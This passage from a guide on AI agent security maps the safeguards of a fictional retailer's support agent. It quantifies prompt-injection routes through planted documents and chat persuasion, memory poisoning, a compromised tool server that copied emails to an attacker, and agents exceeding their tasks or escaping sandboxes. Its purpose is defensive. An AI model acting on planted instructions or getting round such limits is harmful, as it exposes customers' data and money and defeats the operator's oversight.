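Each cell marked "designed" needs a short record of the safeguard's assumption, the evidence and the person responsible for the entry. A safety case for the agent would need the same facts. For file access against the abusive user, the assumption is that customers don't know one another's order numbers. The evidence is a test in May, in which two testers made 200 attempts to talk the agent into showing them another customer's file. The filter missed 60 attempts, and six of those reached the file, each time because the tester had quoted somebody else's order number. File access therefore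 has a miss rate of 10% behind the filter. The head of the database team is responsible for the entry.

The test date matters because the result applies only to the model, prompt and settings used that day. A name is needed because someone has to notice when the assumption stops being true. For example, if Larch starts printing order numbers on the outside of its parcels, the warehouse won't think to tell the people who run the agent.

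### Production, testing and internal use

The matrix so far covers only production, the service that customers use. Larch also has a test environment, where its programmers try out changes, and an internal version that staff use to look things up. The same safeguards are in a different state in each:

| Safeguard | Production | Testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | On | Off, so that programmers can see how the agent behaves alone | Off, because staff write the messages |
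| File access | One customer's file | Every file in a copy of the database | Every file |
| Refund rules | On | An imitation payment program accepts everything | On |
| Approval | Supervisor | Automatic | Supervisors can approve their own requests |
| Sandbox | On | Also reaches a website for downloading software | On |
| Monitor | On | Off | On |

There may be a good reason for each change, but together they leave the test environment open to planted instructions, even though no stranger can write to it. The copied database contains real correspondence, including any document a stranger sent that the filter caught in production. In testing, the agent reads that document with the filter off, every customer's file available and a route to the outside. The refund scenarios hardly matter there because no real money moves.

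Larch's programmers need the filter off, so filling the test database with invented customers is a better remedy than turning the filter back on, because it removes the asset. The assumption about internal use is mistaken. Staff do write the messages, but the agent still reads documents from strangers when it answers them, so the filter should stay on.

Such gaps are easy to overlook, as Anthropic's contractor chats and OpenAI's hacking tests showed. An operator should therefore keep separate entries for each setting. For Larch, that means 90 cells instead of 30, though most take only a moment to fill in. The *AI Exchange*, a guide by OWASP, also suggests logging whether an event took place in production, staging or testing. With that label, an operator can search for every conversation the filter didn't check in minutes.

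### The weakest route

A matrix with 30 or 90 cells tempts people to count the filled ones, or to average the miss rates. Neither number predicts what an attacker will achieve, because he needs only one row. If he knows the system and makes a single attempt, his chance of success is

P(success) = the largest value, over all routes r open to him, of m(r,1) × m(r,2) × … × m(r,k).

Here m(r,i) is the miss rate of layer i on route r, measured on the attempts that all the earlier layers missed.

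Suppose a fraudster wants a particular customer's file. He can open an account and try to persuade the agent in the chat, or he can email a document with planted instructions. Larch tested each route 200 times:

| Route | Filter misses | File access misses, of those | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in the chat | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3% |
| Planted instructions | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 20% |

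The filter is better at spotting planted instructions than persuasion, but no later safeguard catches the planted instructions it misses. With tests of this size, the uncertainty ranges are roughly 1% to 6% for the chat and 15% to 26% for the document. They don't overlap, so the order stays the same.

If Larch spends its budget on the chat and halves that rate to 1.5%, the fraudster's chance stays at 20%, because he would send the document either way. If he instead tries both routes once, and the outcomes are independent, his chance falls from 1 − 0.97 × 0.80 = 22.4% to 1 − 0.985 × 0.80 = 21.2%, which is a very small improvement for the money.

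The cheaper and better change is to the other route, where Larch sets its mail program to send customer data only to the address already on file. When the testers repeat the 40 successful attacks, four still work, because they can persuade the agent to change the address first. The route's success rate falls to 4 in 200, or 2%. The chat is now the weakest route at 3%. Halving its rate would help, but attackers could still use the other route, which works 2% of the time.

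The routes in the formula depend on the attacker. Someone who can bribe a supervisor has a route that an ordinary fraudster lacks, so Larch should do a separate calculation for him. The formula also covers only one attempt per route, so it helps to record, beside the rate, how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody stops him.

#### Faults don't look for the weakest row

For honest errors, the operator should instead add up the expected losses, because an agent that confuses two orders isn't searching for the least protected way to do it. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 refunds a month and gets 1% wrong, which is 20 mistakes. If the refund rules and the supervisors catch 15, the other five, at an average of £60 each, cost £300 a month.

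Larch could have a person check every refund, but at two minutes each this would take about 67 hours a month. It decides to accept the loss, records it as residual risk and agrees to review the decision if there are more than ten uncorrected mistakes in any month. To guard against the dishonest supervisor, Larch decides to send refund alerts to a finance manager who can't approve refunds. This costs almost nothing and fills the empty row with a safeguard designed for that threat.

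### What ATLAS, OWASP and NIST supply

An operator doesn't have to think of every scenario unaided. Several public catalogues help, each with a different part of the matrix:

| Aid | What it supplies | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, from MITRE | Attack techniques, mitigations and real cases | Current, with monthly releases | Which attackers matter, and how well its own safeguards work |
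| OWASP's lists and guides | Ranked risks and, in the *AI Exchange*, controls for each threat | New lists in December 2025 and August 2026 | The order of priorities for its own system, and tests |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Security controls adapted to kinds of AI use, with assumptions | Unfinished, with the part on agents planned last | Nearly everything about agents for now |

#### MITRE ATLAS

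MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July release sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are an adversary's aims at different stages, such as getting initial access or stealing data. Each technique has a maturity grade (feasible, demonstrated or realised) and a label for the kind of system it applies to. Larch could filter for agentic systems, start with the techniques that somebody has already used, and check whether each one fits an existing row in the matrix or needs a new one.

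The catalogue is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The project also began to write playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. An operator could use these playbooks to attack its own agent, which could help provide the evidence that a matrix needs.

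Mapping several attacks to the same catalogue can also reveal steps they share. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Larch also has a chokepoint, because both of the fraudster's routes use another customer's order number to open the file. A database that required more than the number would make both routes harder.

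The tactics in ATLAS describe what an adversary is trying to do, so ATLAS is a poor source of examples of honest errors. It also isn't much help with the supervisor and his friend, because their fraud doesn't attack the AI.

#### OWASP's lists

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. According to SC Media, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which broadly means that a system can do more than its task requires. OWASP (2026) says it checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, which makes this edition better grounded than a survey of opinions. The edition also links its risks to other catalogues, including ATLAS, so an operator can find the matching entries there.

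A separate list covers agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present ten risks, several of which match Larch's rows. "Agent goal hijack" covers planted instructions, and "rogue agents" comes close to the agent that exceeds its task. Others suggest rows that Larch left out:

- poisoned memory, which changes an agent's behaviour long after the first contact;
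- forged messages between agents;
- compromised tools from a supplier;
- persuasive explanations that lead a human approver to accept a harmful action.

The last of these affects a column as well as a row. Larch counts approval as designed to catch honest errors, but a supervisor who reads only the agent's confident account of an order may approve a mistaken one.

A top-ten ranking reflects how important a risk is across many organisations. No general ranking would have put Larch's worst gap, a supervisor who read the alerts about himself, at the top. The *AI Exchange* is more useful for filling in cells because it gives each control's purpose, where it applies and its limits. For example, its entry on limiting how often somebody may use a model warns against doing so where it would block an emergency service. If a model's supplier can't set the limit but the company using the model can,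 OWASP wants the two to record who is responsible.

#### NIST's overlays

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, maintains a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An overlay is a selection from such a catalogue, adapted to a particular use. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the first overlay for AI, with a proposed form for each entry. The form has fields for the control, the stage of the system's life at which it applies, any assumptions, the changes needed for AI and the relevant attack in NIST's list. These fields cover most of what a good cell in a coverage matrix contains, but not the miss rate or test date.

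The outline assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a cybersecurity programme and has put in place NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A small firm that adopted only the AI overlay would lack both. The overlays are optional, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

Larch can't yet use the part it needs. The January outline covers predictive AI, with examples about machine maintenance and job applications, and leaves agents to the last planned volume. NIST intended to issue the first drafts for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and still lists only a concept paper and the outline. That update mainly changed the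 project's name from COSAiS, following an executive order of 29 September under which US agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

#### How strong is the sandbox?

None of these aids would tell Larch whether its particular sandbox is any good. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, makes this complaint about all three, and recommends a newer scheme called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. The scheme divides containment into seven parts, such as network access and credentials, and scores the strength of each:

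| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the program inside can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program inside can't bypass but an operator could reconfigure |
| 3 | The core of the operating system, irreversibly |
| 4 | Nothing needs to, because the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

An operator could add such a score to the sandbox column. For Larch's test environment, removing the network connection would score 4, and a rule that allows only the download site might score 2. The score still describes the design. Most of the 26 products in the taxonomy's collection have scores inferred from documentation, as TechRadar acknowledges, so a buyer should run the tests that come with the taxonomy.

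The same caution applies to a matrix full of reassuring entries. Many security teams use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, to colour in the techniques they can detect. A team may colour in a technique whether it detects nearly every variant or only the textbook version. MITRE has been working on this problem, and a summary in its *Blog Posts* describes a method for measuring the depth and quality of detection "beyond an ATT&CK heatmap".

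### A map of published defences

Researchers have also drawn a coverage map for the whole field. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and placed them on a grid. Its seven rows are parts of an agent system:

- the model;
- its planning;
- its memory;
- its tools;
- its coordination with other agents;
- the outside software it depends on;
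- the arrangements for governing it.

The first three columns are for attacks that do harm at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth is for attacks with no limit on when they do harm, such as a hidden trigger in the weights or a slow drift in behaviour.

Seven of the 28 cells contain no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. Two of the seven concern outside software, such as a compromised component that does damage in a later session or lies dormant.

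The seven empty cells are less alarming than they sound, because only 18 of the papers are about defences. If each had covered a single cell, at least ten cells would have been empty. An empty cell means only that this search found no published defence. Chu coded all the papers alone and left out most conference talks and vendors' advisories, and companies may use unpublished defences. The three cells with known attacks and no known defence deserve more attention than the total.

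The columns may be the most useful part for an operator. Larch had imagined only attacks that work immediately. If its agent keeps notes on customers between conversations, a stranger could plant a false note today that leads to a wrong refund next month. The filter checks messages when they arrive, and the note would look like the agent's own. Chu cites an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries with a 98.2% success rate. No benchmark in the survey tests such delayed attacks, so Larch would have to design its own test.

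#### Can a safeguard in one place stop an attack in another?

Chu also argues that a defence at one level of the system cannot detect an attack at another. If a safeguard reads only one kind of data, an attack that leaves that data unchanged does not make it any more likely to raise an alarm. An attacker will therefore look for an unprotected level, much as he looks for the weakest route.

The argument is valid, but only for an attack that never shows up in the data the safeguard reads, and most attacks have to show up somewhere to do harm. The payment program can't detect the false note in the agent's memory, but it can detect the refund the note eventually causes, and a limit on refunds applies to that refund as it does to any other. So the argument is a good reason to distrust a filter as protection for the agent's memory, but it doesn't show that Larch needs a separate safeguard at all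 seven levels for every scenario.

### When the matrix needs a review

A matrix describes the system on the day somebody filled it in. Some events should lead to a review straight away, without waiting for the annual one:

- **A new tool.** If Larch lets the agent change delivery addresses, the rule that data goes only to the address on file becomes much weaker.
- **A more capable model.** An agent that couldn't find a flaw in the sandbox last year may find one now. The entries for the agent exceeding its task depend on this most, but a better model may also be harder to fool, so the filter's figures need a new test too.
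- **Changed access.** A new group of users, a shared password or a supervisor's account for the night shift can make an assumption false while every program stays the same.
- **A new supplier.** Outside components bring their own attackers. Chu describes a compromised tool server called Postmark MCP that added a hidden recipient to outgoing emails, so that an attacker received copies for some time before anybody noticed.
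- **An incident outside the scope.** If something happens that fits no row, the list of scenarios was incomplete, and adding one row for that incident is rarely enough. The operator should ask what else the same oversight left out.

An operator can miss some of these events because they happen at another company. Larch rents its model, and the supplier may update it overnight, as happened to one of the judges in Yang's study. The *AI Exchange* recommends logging new model versions and changes to prompts and safeguards. Larch could have its system compare the current model version with the one in the test record and notify the person responsible when they differ.

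People would soon stop reporting changes if every small one triggered a full review of 90 cells. The recorded assumptions let the operator search for the entries that a change affects. When the agent becomes able to change addresses, Larch needs to recheck the cells that mention addresses, but not the sandbox.

### Threats that nobody imagined

A matrix contains only the threats that people thought to include. The designers of the cash machines in Anderson's study would have listed brilliant codebreakers and left out the bank clerk in Hastings. A table that looks complete may even make this worse, because people stop looking for missing threats.

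Better lists help a little. The catalogues draw on other people's experience, and Chu names six types of actor for an operator to go through, from the model's developer to suppliers and other agents. But no list is complete, so some safeguards have to work even when nobody knows the cause in advance. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and controlling what the system can reach and do. He works for a security company, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything.

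Larch can add a row called "cause unknown" and ask which safeguards would still limit the harm. The filter drops out immediately, since it looks for particular kinds of manipulation. A limit on the total the agent may refund in an hour stays in, whether the refunds come from a fraudster, a programming error or something nobody has a name for yet. The largest possible loss is then

maximum loss = hourly limit × hours until somebody stops the agent.

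The agent normally pays about £170 an hour, so Larch sets the limit at £500 an hour to allow for busy periods. If something goes wrong at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the loss can reach 60 × £500 = £30,000. If an alert gets someone to step in within two hours, the loss can't exceed £1,000, and if the banks then reverse 70% of the payments, at most £300 is lost. The limit, the alert and the recovery each reduce the loss even if Larch didn't foresee what went wrong.

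These measures also depend on assumptions, so they need entries in the matrix. The limit must be in the payment program, where the agent can't change it. The monitor must watch the total, since a program that looks only for known patterns may miss a new one. Somebody must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. OWASP advises operators to do this through the infrastructure, by cancelling the agent's credentials, taking away its tools or isolating its session, and to decide before launch which events should trigger a stop.

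Response speed is easy to leave out of the mapping. A TechRadar article criticises the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy for scoring whether logs exist but not how fast an anomaly reaches a person, and for not covering what happens after containment fails. The article calls for automatic shutdown first and human officers second, as in nuclear plants. For Larch, an automatic stop at the hourly limit is an easy decision, because a mistaken stop only delays some refunds. A hospital whose agent schedules operations would have to think harder about how a sudden stop would affect patients.

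The evidence for the row should come from a drill. One evening, without warning the support team, a manager has the agent pay a series of unusual refunds to accounts that the firm controls, and measures how long it takes someone to shut the agent down. If it takes nine hours, the maximum loss is £4,500, regardless of the figure in the plan.

Customer data is harder to protect in this way. Larch can limit the agent to 60 files an hour, so that two hours of an unknown failure expose at most 120 customers, but it can't reverse a leak. Recovery contributes little against irreversible losses, so the limit has to be low enough that the firm could accept the worst case. Some harms aren't covered by the limits on files or refunds. If the agent promises a free sofa to everyone who complains, it opens no unusual files and pays no refunds, so Larch may learn of the promises only when customers ask for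 their sofas.
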